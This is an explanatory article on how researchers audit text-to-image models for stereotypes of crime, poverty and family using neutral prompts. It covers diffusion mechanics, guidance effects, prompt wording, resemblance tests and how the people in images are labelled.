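# Stereotypes of crime, poverty and family in AI-generated images, and how neutral prompts are used to test for them

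## What counts as a stereotype in a generated image, and how does one get there?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and FLUX are well-known families of such models. Since the early 2020s, researchers have audited them by sending the same prompts many times and measuring the resulting images. Many of these audits examine what kinds of people appear when the prompt doesn't specify, and whether the images match old beliefs about who commits crimes, who is poor and what a proper family looks like.

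The prompt "a photo of a homeless person" specifies only the medium and one fact about the person's housing. It leaves open the person's skin tone, sex and age, what they are wearing and how dirty it is, whether the scene is a pavement, a shelter or the back seat of a car, whether the person is asleep or chatting with a friend, and whether the mood is pitiful or ordinary. A photo has to show most of these details.

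Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, list details that short descriptions leave out, including the camera angle, which can make a subject look powerful or vulnerable. They suggested that a system could either keep the picture as vague as the words, for instance by turning the figure away from the viewer, or return a varied set of pictures. Otherwise, they expected, correlations in the training data would probably determine the missing details. A model's default is what it shows most often when the prompt leaves an attribute open. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, reported an early example in Stable Diffusion, which at the time tended to produce White men for neutral words such as "person", "student" and even "couple".

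### From prompt to picture

What follows describes open models, whose parts researchers can take apart. Closed commercial products may differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

Image generators learn from pictures on the web, each paired with the text that appeared beside it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, old models that still appear in a lot of research, learned from the 2.3 billion pairs in the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection, according to Seshadri, Singh and Elazar in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023).

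A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Older models use an encoder named CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions and so can place words and images in the same space.

To train an image generator, software mixes each training picture with random static, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely, and a neural network learns to predict the static from the mixed image and the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and repeatedly removes some of the static the network predicts, until an image is left. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image and decompress it at the end. Different static gives a different picture, so a single image is very weak evidence of what the system produces by default.

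Then there is guidance, a setting that trades variety for closeness to the prompt. In each round the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system combines them. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule, which in words is:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

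At *w* = 1, the empty-prompt part cancels out and the system follows the prompt as the network learned it. Above 1, the system goes further in the prompt's direction than the network learned to.

A hypothetical example shows how guidance can affect who appears in an image. Suppose the empty prompt yields men and women equally often, and "a photo of a thief" yields 60% men at *w* = 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the idealised theory, guidance raises the prompt's contribution to those odds to the power *w*. If sex is the only thing that varies, the odds become 2.25 to 1 at *w* = 2 and about 21 to 1, or 95% men, at *w* = 7.5, the default in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Real models follow this rule far less neatly, but guidance can still turn a mild lean into a strong one without changing what the network has learned.

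### Where an association gets in

The web images used to train image generators are an obvious possible source of stereotypes. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million human figures in a smaller LAION collection, then looked at images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared 57% more often in those images, people classified as Black 51% more often, and people classified as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People classified as White or East Asian each appeared 22% less often. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a judge, so these percentages measure who appears in images with such captions, not who is described as a criminal. In machine-written descriptions of the same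 figures, poverty and hunger were among the topics most closely tied to Black women, and pregnancy was among those most closely tied to White women.

Much of the gender association in the training data passes into generated images. Girrbach and colleagues found that a straight-line fit based on how often a word occurs with pictures of women or men predicts 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and two early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the test words occurred with people who weren't White. The training data link crime words with Black or Middle Eastern people, and it is reasonable to infer that this link passes into generated images, but the study was unable to measure whether it does.

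The text encoder can carry its own associations. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LightFair* that CLIP places the word "CEO" closer to the average picture of a male CEO than of a female one, and does the reverse for "nurse". Across 80 occupations, the larger this difference in distance, the more Stable Diffusion's images skewed toward one gender. In the six occupations examined more closely, the denoising network amplified the bias from the encoder.

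In some newer models a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads the prompt in place of the older encoder. One might hope that a better reader would make fewer assumptions. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found the reverse when they compared four such models, among them Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older encoders: the newer kind gave more uneven results at every level of prompt detail. The two sets of models surely differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone can't convict the language model. A test inside the models is more telling. The language model reads each prompt under a fixed built-in instruction, and when the researchers removed that instruction, gender associations in the encoded text weakened. When they turned the encoded text back into words, gendered terms appeared that nobody had typed. Those terms matched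 the people in the images 64% of the time, which is hard to interpret, since two things that both lean male will often agree by chance. (Prompt rewriting, where software changes the user's words before the image is made, is one more way in.)

The guidance setting also affects the share of women in generated images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women for an occupation averaged 15.9 percentage points. In another test on 25 occupations, more guidance raised the share of men in 96.2% of the prompts for mostly male occupations, but raised the share of women in only 39.6% of those for mostly female ones. They attribute this to FLUX.2's empty prompt, which leans female and which guidance subtracts,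 so the starting point in the arithmetic above isn't 50–50. Guidance exaggerates the difference between a prompt and the empty prompt, and that difference doesn't always favour the majority group.

The number of denoising steps also affects the images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means that women went from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. They also trained small models on deliberately biased data, and found that the images were less biased than the data at low guidance and more biased at high guidance. An audit should therefore report its settings, since its results depend partly on them.

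Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, suspect the compression stage too, because it may discard details that are rare in the training pictures, such as particular skin tones. That's plausible, though they don't quantify the effect. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) describes a possible loop in which stereotyped output goes onto the web and then into the training data of later models.

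### Four findings that share the name "bias"

Suppose a model generates a hundred images from the prompt "a person eating soup" and 75 of them show men. This is a skew, an unequal distribution of groups across the images for one prompt. It may well deserve attention, but it isn't a stereotype, because there is no popular belief that links eating soup with men.

Now suppose the prompt is "a shoplifter" and 75 of the pictures show young Black men. This skew is also a stereotype, because it links a group to a role, trait or condition in a way that the prompt did not ask for and that matches a widespread social belief. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a portrait of a Black woman is harmless, and so is the phrase "an angry person", but showing that portrait in response to that phrase repeats an old slur. The stereotype is in the pairing of words and picture, so someone who sees only the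 image can't spot it. A single pairing could also be chance, so audits look for the link across many images. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) summarises early tests that found such links in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, including for prompts that named no group.

Amplification means that generated images have a larger skew than a baseline, the distribution they are compared with. Suppose 60% of training images with "prisoner" in the caption show dark-skinned men, and 80% of generated images of prisoners do. The skew is amplified by 20 percentage points relative to the training data. It might not be amplified at all relative to the population of a particular prison, so the term means little without a stated baseline.

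Even with a baseline, it's easy to misjudge how much a model exaggerates a stereotype. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of 62 occupations with the model's training pictures. In their first comparison, the share of women was on average 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated images. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it surprises them. They did so in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. A prompt like "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, and among training pictures whose captions don't mention it either, only about 10% of the engineers were women. When the researchers limited the comparison to training pictures whose captions were worded like the prompts and had no gender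 words, the average difference fell to 4.35 points. When they used the captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

These results date from 2023 and the model is now obsolete, but the lesson about like-for-like comparison still applies. The 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues overlooks it and still gives the engineers as its example of amplification. Whatever the comparison shows, a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten.

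A head count will miss the last of the four, degrading depiction. Imagine a hundred pictures for "a family having dinner" in which every ethnic group appears in proportion to the census, but the White families sit in bright kitchens while the South Asian families all sit in bare rooms with very little on the table. The set would still be a degrading depiction of South Asian families. Much the same can happen with a marked prompt, one that names a group. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models produced images of poverty for prompts about Africa. Some researchers would reasonably classify degrading depiction as stereotyping, but it needs a separate name here because an auditor has to look for it differently, in the clothes, rooms and postures.

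### What kind of harm this is

Representational harm comes from portraying a group as a stereotype, demeaning it, or hardly showing it at all, even if no particular person loses anything. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution of goods, services or opportunities, as when a landlord turns down one group of tenants more often than another. A charity leaflet in which every poor person is Black does representational harm even if the charity distributes its money fairly.

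Representational harm can lead to other kinds of harm. Wan and colleagues warn that if police used an image model to help sketch a suspect, the model's default face for an offender could contribute to a false conviction. They do not report a case of this happening, and most of what image audits find is representational harm, or the potential for it.

### Why crime, poverty and family are hard cases

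Crime, poverty and family have no distinctive look. A firefighter can be recognised by a uniform, but a thief's face and clothes don't show that they took something. Poverty is a shortage of money, and family is kinship or care between people. An image of any of these therefore needs visual cues, such as a hood for a thief, a cardboard sign for poverty, or matching jumpers on a sofa for a family, and the choice of person to depict can become another cue.

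Research has also concentrated on occupations rather than crime, poverty or family. Of the 32 works on gender bias that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt with occupations, as do most of the measurements of generated images above. Occupations are convenient to study because labour statistics give at least a rough idea of who does each job. For "a criminal", it isn't clear whom to count, since people who break the law, people who are arrested and people in prison are different populations. An image of "a family" involves choices about who is in it, as well as their skin tone and clothing, because the word doesn't specify whether there are one or two parents, a grandmother, or any children.

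## What makes a prompt neutral, and how is neutrality tested?

A neutral prompt names no gender, race, age, nationality or other group. Its neutrality depends only on its wording, so the images it produces may still be unbalanced. Auditors use such prompts because any group that appears in the images must have come from the system. If unbalanced images were enough to make a prompt "not neutral", no audit could find which groups a system shows by default.

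Checking the words is harder than it sounds, partly because researchers use "neutral" for several different kinds of prompt.

### Bare, role and paired prompts

A bare prompt, such as "a person" or "someone", specifies a human being and nothing else. It shows what kind of person a model generates from almost no information.

A role prompt adds a job, an act or a condition, as in "a criminal" or "a homeless person". Its results mix the model's general default with whatever the model links to the role. If a model shows men 70% of the time for "a person" and 72% of the time for "a burglar", the second figure is very little evidence that the model links burglary with men.

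Paired prompts come in a positive and a negative version, such as "a loving family" and "a divorced family", and the auditor compares the resulting images. The two versions rarely differ only in tone. "Divorced" is gloomier than "loving", but it also states a fact about the household, so showing only one parent is a fair reading of the prompt. Changing the family's skin tone is not, because divorce implies nothing about skin tone. "A married family" would be a closer match for "a divorced family", though the phrase is awkward in English.

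Role prompts are the hardest to classify as neutral. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues put ten descriptors into the prompt "A photo of the face of ..." and had Stable Diffusion make 100 images of each. The descriptors included "a thug", "an illegal person" and "a poor person", none of which names a demographic group. They argue that users can get stereotyped images even when they avoid identity words, and they compare the opposite belief to the "colourblind" idea that ignoring race is enough to be fair.

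Prompts without identity terms still differ in how much social meaning their words carry. "Criminal", in its plain sense, means someone who has committed a crime. "Thug" means a violent criminal, and in American usage it has also served as a coded insult for Black men. "An illegal person" is an odd phrase, since laws forbid acts rather than people, and Bianchi and colleagues connect it to American ideas about Latin American immigrants. If a model produces brown faces for this prompt, it may only have learned how people use the phrase. The images still repeat the stereotype, but they are weaker evidence that the model links an ethnic group with lawbreaking as such. A skew for "a criminal" is better evidence of that link, because the word itself implies less about ethnicity.

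An auditor can partly separate the effect of the dictionary meaning of "thug" from the effect of its slang use by running the same sentence three times, with "a criminal", "a violent criminal" and "a thug". "A violent criminal" keeps the dictionary meaning of "thug" without the slang, so a difference between the images for those two phrases comes mostly from the slang.

Bianchi and colleagues also object to the request itself, because a model can't show "the face of a poor person" without making assumptions. A wider frame at least lets the model show poverty through something other than the face.

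Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tried to check whether prompts were neutral before generating any images. They built 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene. The neutral version leaves an attribute open, another adds the stereotypical attribute and the third adds its opposite. For example, "A person at a grocery counter counting a few bills" has a "poor" version and a "rich" version. Given all three versions together, four language models identified the neutral one in 78% to 99% of the sets, depending on the model. Given each prompt alone, they classified 74% to 89% of the neutral ones as neutral.

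But when the researchers had another language model look for subtler hints in a sample of 300 candidate scenes, it found no cue towards either side in only 37% of the neutral versions, compared with 98% of plain "a photo of ..." prompts. The grocery counter prompt, for example, doesn't contain the word "poor", but it describes someone counting out a few bills for food, which people don't usually picture the rich doing.

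IMPLICIT-Bench also uses "neutral" in a narrower sense than the one above, because a prompt only has to leave one attribute open. For example, "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait" counts as neutral about wealth, although it would be a marked prompt in most audits because it names a nationality.

### Four ways to ask for anybody

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested four minimal prompts that most English speakers would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". He used each prompt to generate 400 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and 400 with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for a total of 3,200, using the versions available on 28 January 2026. He fixed the resolution, left the other settings at their defaults and kept every image. Face-analysis software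 then classified the main face in each image by perceived gender (man or woman only), race and age, and he measured skin tone separately.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four together | 70.6% | 6.3% |

With 400 images per cell, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the range in GPT's results. Testing only "a human being" would suggest that GPT almost never depicts women, while testing only "someone" would suggest that it depicts them more often than men. The overall figure of 70.6% also depends on the choice of wordings, and would be 85% without "someone".

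Gemini produced women 93.7% of the time overall, and Balestri concludes that wording made a negligible difference to its output. The difference is nearly negligible in percentage points, but the four wordings rank in the same order for both models, from "a human being" with the most men to "someone" with the fewest. Two rankings of four items agree by chance one time in 24, so this is only suggestive. Still, the wordings seem to shift gender in similar ways in both models, even though the models' overall gender balances are very different.

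The wording of the prompt hardly affected the race of the figures. The software classified 96.9% of GPT's figures and 95.9% of Gemini's as White, or 96.4% overall. It found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600 images. Among GPT's it found 38 Black people, six Asian people and no Middle Eastern people. The estimated ages averaged 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini, with very few children or old people. An auditor therefore can't tell whether two wordings are interchangeable without trying both, because they can produce similar results for race and very different results for gender.

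Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for the overrepresentation of men in web images, while GPT stayed closer to its training data. This is a reasonable guess, but he treated both systems as black boxes, and hidden prompt rewriting could produce the same pattern.

Earlier models also had opposite gender defaults. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) gave the bare prompt "person" to two now-obsolete models. Men appeared in 70% of DALL-E 2's images, while women appeared in 66% of Stable Diffusion's.

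Not every model defaults to White people, and a single model's default can change with the prompt. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) gave five open models the prompt "A photo of a/an [profession]" for ten professions. The Chinese model Qwen-Image produced 95–99% East Asian people for nearly all of them, but 98% White people for "politician". In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, Qwen-Image and the three other models they tried all showed a White couple when given a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony.

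Both models Balestri tested now have successors, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Dai and colleagues used a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to score the successors' pictures for stereotyping from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. These averages don't describe prompts in general, because the researchers picked scenes in which Qwen-Image had leaned towards a stereotype. They also don't show whether the successors still depict "someone" as a woman.

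### Does "photorealistic" matter?

The word "photorealistic" in Balestri's prompts is a stylistic constraint, although he describes the prompts as free of them. He added it to discourage drawings, and the software found a face in every image. But people seldom write "photorealistic" under real photographs. They use it for paintings, game characters and computer renders, which have their own conventions about who is depicted and how young and smooth those people look.

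The word "photorealistic" can't explain by itself why "someone" and "a human being" gave such different results, because both prompts contained it. It could account for some of what the images share, such as youth or whiteness. It could also affect one wording more than another, and "a human being, photorealistic" does sound a little like a request for a 3D model. Balestri used the word in every prompt, so his data can't show whether it had either effect. Repeating the test with "a photo of" in front, and again with nothing added, would take another 3,200 images each time.

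### Testing by resemblance

All of these counts depend on a person or a program classifying each figure, which an indirect test tries to avoid. The auditor generates one set of images from the neutral prompt and one from each marked version, then measures which marked set the neutral set most resembles. If the images for "a person" look much more like those for "a man" than those for "a woman", a man seems to be the model's default.

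Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that is now outdated. Their base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the marked versions named a gender, a continent, a country or a combination of these. They wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" to avoid confusing place with ethnicity. They made 50 images for each of 136 prompts and used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers. To compare two prompts, they measured the similarity between every image from one and every image from the other, then averaged the 2,500 scores. A score near 1 means the images are very alike, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

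"A person" scored 0.64 against "a man", 0.59 against "a woman" and 0.41 against "a person of nonbinary gender". By continent, it scored 0.71 against Europe and 0.68 against North America, but just over 0.4 against Africa and Asia. Among countries, the United States scored highest at 0.77 and Papua New Guinea lowest at 0.31.

These scores reflect everything CLIP picks up, including clothes, light and background, so 0.64 doesn't mean 64% men. The gap between "man" and "woman" is also small, and Naik and Nushi counted mostly women in images from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. The two studies used different model versions, sentences and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gender result deserves little weight.

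The geographical result is better supported. Ghosh and Caliskan found that the American images scored highest even though they were more varied than the Papua New Guinean ones, which should have lowered their score. If every image's list of numbers is scaled to the same length, the average score over all pairs depends only on the average of each set. The members of a varied set partly cancel out in that average, so the set tends to score lower against everything. Naik and Nushi also generated everyday scenes, such as a park or a wedding, with and without a country in the prompt. The scenes generated without one were closest to those for places like the United States and Germany, and far from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea.

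Another worry is that CLIP has its own biases. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too, but a measure that shares the model's biases is still a bad measure. Their better answer is that they also judged pairs of images by eye, and those judgements agreed closely with the scores.

The indirect test is most useful when an image contains no people to label. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, applied it to cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For cars, the base prompt was "car, one product only, no people", and one marked version was "car for women, one product only, no people". Each of the eight objects had one base prompt and a marked prompt for each of nine groups. Five models generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images.

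A vision-language model recorded features such as colour and body type. For each feature, the researchers compared the base images with a group's images using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If ten of the 20 plain cars are black and ten are silver, while all 20 "cars for men" are black, the divergence for colour is 0.31.

| Group named in the prompt | Average divergence from the plain object |
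|---|---|
| Middle-aged | 0.222 |
| White | 0.234 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| Asian | 0.269 |
| Young adults | 0.270 |
| Black | 0.284 |
| Latinx | 0.291 |
| Women | 0.295 |
| Elderly | 0.302 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral objects most resemble those made for middle-aged, White and male buyers. The evidence is strongest for age, since objects for middle-aged buyers were among the two closest to the neutral object in all five models. Objects for White buyers were among the two closest in three models. The evidence for men is weaker. In FLUX.2 Pro, objects for men were further from the neutral object than those for women or any other group except the elderly. The combined profile comes from averaging the five models, and the researchers note that no single model matches it completely.

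The study also lacks a control. Every marked prompt both adds a buyer and names the buyer's group, so a further prompt, "car for people", would show how much the images change when a prompt mentions any buyer. With only 20 images per set, even two batches from the same prompt would differ somewhat. Choi and colleagues checked for this by reshuffling the images at random, and about three-quarters of the 360 group comparisons were statistically significant at the strict threshold they used.

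Small changes in wording can also affect the images. Two of the models produced menstrual cups when given the prompt "cup for women". Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias they saw, but it seems more likely to be the result of an ambiguous prompt. When they replaced "for" with "designed for" in a smaller test, the differences between groups shrank by 10.6%. "Targeted at" left those differences almost unchanged but made the images within each group 6.6% more uniform.

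The indirect test assumes that a marked prompt produces the group it names, but often it doesn't. Dai and colleagues looked at scenes where Qwen-Image had shown the stereotype in all three of its neutral images. When they asked for the stereotype, they got it 97% of the time. When they asked for the opposite, they got it only 54% of the time, and 31% of the images from those prompts still showed the stereotype. "A woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every image they sampled. If an auditor used those images to represent women, the neutral prompt would look closer to women than it is. Someone therefore has to check who appears in the marked images, so the indirect test still requires some labelling.

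### Choices that move the result

Most audits, including those by Bianchi and colleagues and Sufian and colleagues, change one word or phrase in a fixed sentence, so a difference between the images for "a thug" and "a lawyer" can't come from the rest of the sentence. The fixed wording still affects the images. "The face of" implies a close-up, which may crop out the street behind a homeless person or the other people in a household. Using a fixed sentence can also make a finding look more general than it is, as Balestri showed with four wordings.

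Testing several paraphrases of a prompt can add cues that the original lacked. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a language model to write ten neutral paraphrases of a plain request for a person in each of 12 occupations. For a fashion model, one was "A model posing dramatically on a sleek runway under bright lights", and others mentioned minimalist makeup and jewellery. None of them specifies a gender, but makeup and jewellery strongly suggest one, and the runway adds a particular setting. It's safer to change one word at a time, or at least to have people who don't know the purpose of the test check that the paraphrases add nothing new.

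A random seed is a number that determines the static an image starts from. Ghosh and Caliskan left the seeds random because ordinary users get a new one every time. Sufian and colleagues used the same seeds for all five of their models, which makes the run repeatable. Sharing seeds between prompts also lets an auditor compare a single model's results image by image, because "a homeless person" and "a Black homeless person" then start from the same static. This mostly doesn't work across models, since different designs turn the same static into unrelated pictures.

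Seeds also matter when auditors choose which prompts to report. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because at least one of two automatic judges rated images from three seeds as leaning towards the stereotype. When they later re-ran about 300 of the kept scenes on new seeds, the share that one of the judges rated as leaning that way fell from 87% to 61%. The lean was real, but partly due to chance in the original images. Auditors who try fifty prompts and plan to publish the five worst should first generate new images for those five.

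Default settings are sensible for studying what users get, but they aren't neutral, since guidance, the number of denoising steps and a model's built-in instruction can each bias the images. Companies also change their defaults with little notice, so an audit should report the date as well as the model name.

If a system refuses the most sensitive prompts, its remaining images may make it look less biased than it is, which is easy to overlook. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' neutral requests, mostly ones about race, religion and profession.

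The language of the prompt also matters, because a prompt that names no gender is much easier to write in English than in German or French. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 nouns whose grammatical gender clashes with the usual stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. The nouns came from five gendered languages, and the study compared each with its English and Chinese translations, using 28,800 images from DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Masculine nouns produced 73% men, compared with 22% for their English translations. Feminine nouns produced 38% women, which is only about 3 percentage points more than English according to the study's detailed results, although the abstract implies a gap of 10. In German, DALL-E 3 produced 28 points fewer women for feminine nouns than for their English translations.

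The nouns were chosen to create a conflict, so ordinary words may have a weaker effect. But anyone translating "a homeless person" into German still faces the problem. "Ein Obdachloser" is masculine, and "eine obdachlose Person" is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, so neither quite matches the English prompt. An inclusive form isn't automatically neutral either. German writers sometimes put an asterisk inside a noun to include all genders, and *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) reports that this could change the people in the images from men to women but not from women to men. The likely cause is the way the software splits up the unusual spelling.

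Person-first wording raises a similar difficulty. It puts the person before the condition, as in "a person with a disability", while the identity-first form is "a disabled person". *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) explains that the choice is contested because person-first wording stresses personhood and identity-first wording affirms disability as membership in a community.

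Neither person-first wording ("a person with a disability") nor identity-first wording ("a disabled person") guarantees a less stereotyped picture, whichever is more respectful. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), nearly 100% of one model's images for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. The study compared these with images for named conditions such as hearing loss, not for "a disabled person", so it can't show whether person-first wording reduced or increased the stereotyping.

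*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses "photo of a person with a disability" as its generic reference and compares more specific prompts with it. The phrase works for that comparison, but it names a group, so it isn't a neutral prompt for testing whom the model depicts by default.

### An audit of "a homeless person"

A small audit might combine these choices by using nine prompts, each beginning with "a photo of", and generating 100 images per prompt.

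Three prompts express the same idea in different words: "a homeless person", "a person experiencing homelessness" and "a person without a home". Two are controls: "a person" and "a person on a city street". The last four are marked versions: "a Black homeless person", "a White homeless person", "a homeless man" and "a homeless woman".

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The three wordings with one another | The effect of phrasing |
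| "a homeless person" with "a person" | What homelessness adds to the model's general default |
| "a homeless person" with "a person on a city street" | What homelessness adds beyond an outdoor urban setting |
| "a homeless person" with each marked version | Which of the four the unmarked images most resemble |
| The Black version with the White version | Whether naming race changes the clothes, surroundings or posture |
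| The male version with the female version | Whether naming gender changes them |

Suppose men make up 80% of the images for "a homeless person", 60% for "a person" and 75% for "a person on a city street". The share of men is 20 points higher for "a homeless person" than for "a person", but 15 of those points also appear when the prompt only adds a city street. The model may therefore associate men with streets more than with homelessness, which an auditor would miss without the street prompt as a control.

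The samples are too small to be conclusive, though. With 100 images per prompt, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it's probably real. The 5-point difference between "a homeless person" and the street control has a margin almost as wide, so it could easily be due to chance. Shrinking that margin to 5 points would take roughly 530 images per prompt. An audit this small can detect large skews but shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about small ones.

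If "a person without a home" gives very different pictures, the auditor should look at them before attributing the difference to the model, because the phrase could also describe a refugee or someone between flats. For the resemblance test, it helps to compare one half of the 100 unmarked images with the other half to see how much they differ by chance. The test can only show which of the four marked versions is closest, so it can't detect a default towards other groups, such as elderly or Latino people, unless someone labels the unmarked images directly.

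The auditor should run the nine prompts in mixed order over the same few days, so that an unannounced update doesn't affect only some of them. The auditor should also write down the main comparisons before looking at any pictures, because with nine sets of images and dozens of visible details, such as beards and blankets, some difference will always turn up.

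## How do auditors decide who an image shows, and how sure can they be?

Before auditors can report that 80% of the homeless people in a model's images are men, a person or program has to label each figure. Auditors could ask the people in photographs about themselves, but a generated figure has no ancestry, date of birth or gender identity. Auditors can therefore record only perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race or age that a rater or program infers from the image.

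A correct label is hard to define. To test a labelling method, researchers usually compare its labels with those given by people, or with the group named in the prompt, assuming that the model drew that group. But people disagree about labels, and models don't always draw the group named. Even when a model follows a prompt for "a Black woman", it may draw an unusually typical face, which is easier to label than the faces a neutral prompt produces.

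### People as labellers

The easiest check is to have one researcher label images using a list of categories. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and used software to label their gender. One of them then labelled 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48, or 96%. With so few images, the true rate of agreement could be from about 87% to 99%. They concede that with only one reviewer, they can't tell whether a second person would have given the same labels.

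Naik and Nushi paid three crowd workers to label each image and kept a label if at least two of them agreed. They dropped an image as "unclear" if all three labels differed. Majority voting removes careless mistakes, but not errors that come from a belief all three workers share. Dropping disputed images also removes the most ambiguous figures, so the people a model draws look easier to categorise than they are.

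Raw agreement between raters can be misleading. Suppose 90% of a set of images show men, and two bored raters each answer "man" 90% of the time without looking. They will still agree on 82% of the images. Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agreed on 90% of these images, alpha would be 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44, which is mediocre.

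How well people agree depends on what they are judging. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), 19 raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Dai and colleagues had twelve student volunteers from their own research group rate how strongly images showed a stereotype. The raters' agreement (alpha) was 0.65 for gender stereotypes and 0.42 for socioeconomic ones, although the socioeconomic score is based on only six scenes.

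### Programs as labellers

Common face-analysis programs such as FairFace and DeepFace find a face, crop it, and pass it to a neural network that learned its categories from labelled photographs. CLIP can do a similar job by checking whether an image is closer to the words "a man" or "a woman". An auditor can also ask a vision-language model, such as InternVL, who the image shows.

Measured accuracy varied across three recent tests. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts such as "a group of three Black women", so the answer was known for all 1,832 faces. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on real photographs. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators label 1,000 generated images in *BiasIG*.

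| Program | Test images | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Generated, group named in the prompt | 99.7% | 95.7% | – |
| CLIP | Generated, group named in the prompt | 99.9% | 95.3% | – |
| DeepFace | Generated, group named in the prompt | 92.7% | 87.7% | – |
| FairFace | Real photographs | 97.0% | 90.0% | 73.0% |
| CLIP | Generated, labelled by people | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
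| InternVL | Generated, labelled by people | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, retrained on FairFace's photographs | Generated, labelled by people | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP classified race correctly 95% of the time in one test and 71% in another. The first test kept only images in which a detector had found exactly the requested number of faces, which probably removed many of the hard cases. The researchers may also have used different versions of CLIP or worded the categories differently. An accuracy figure therefore describes how a program performed on a particular set of images, and an auditor can't assume it holds for pictures of burglars.

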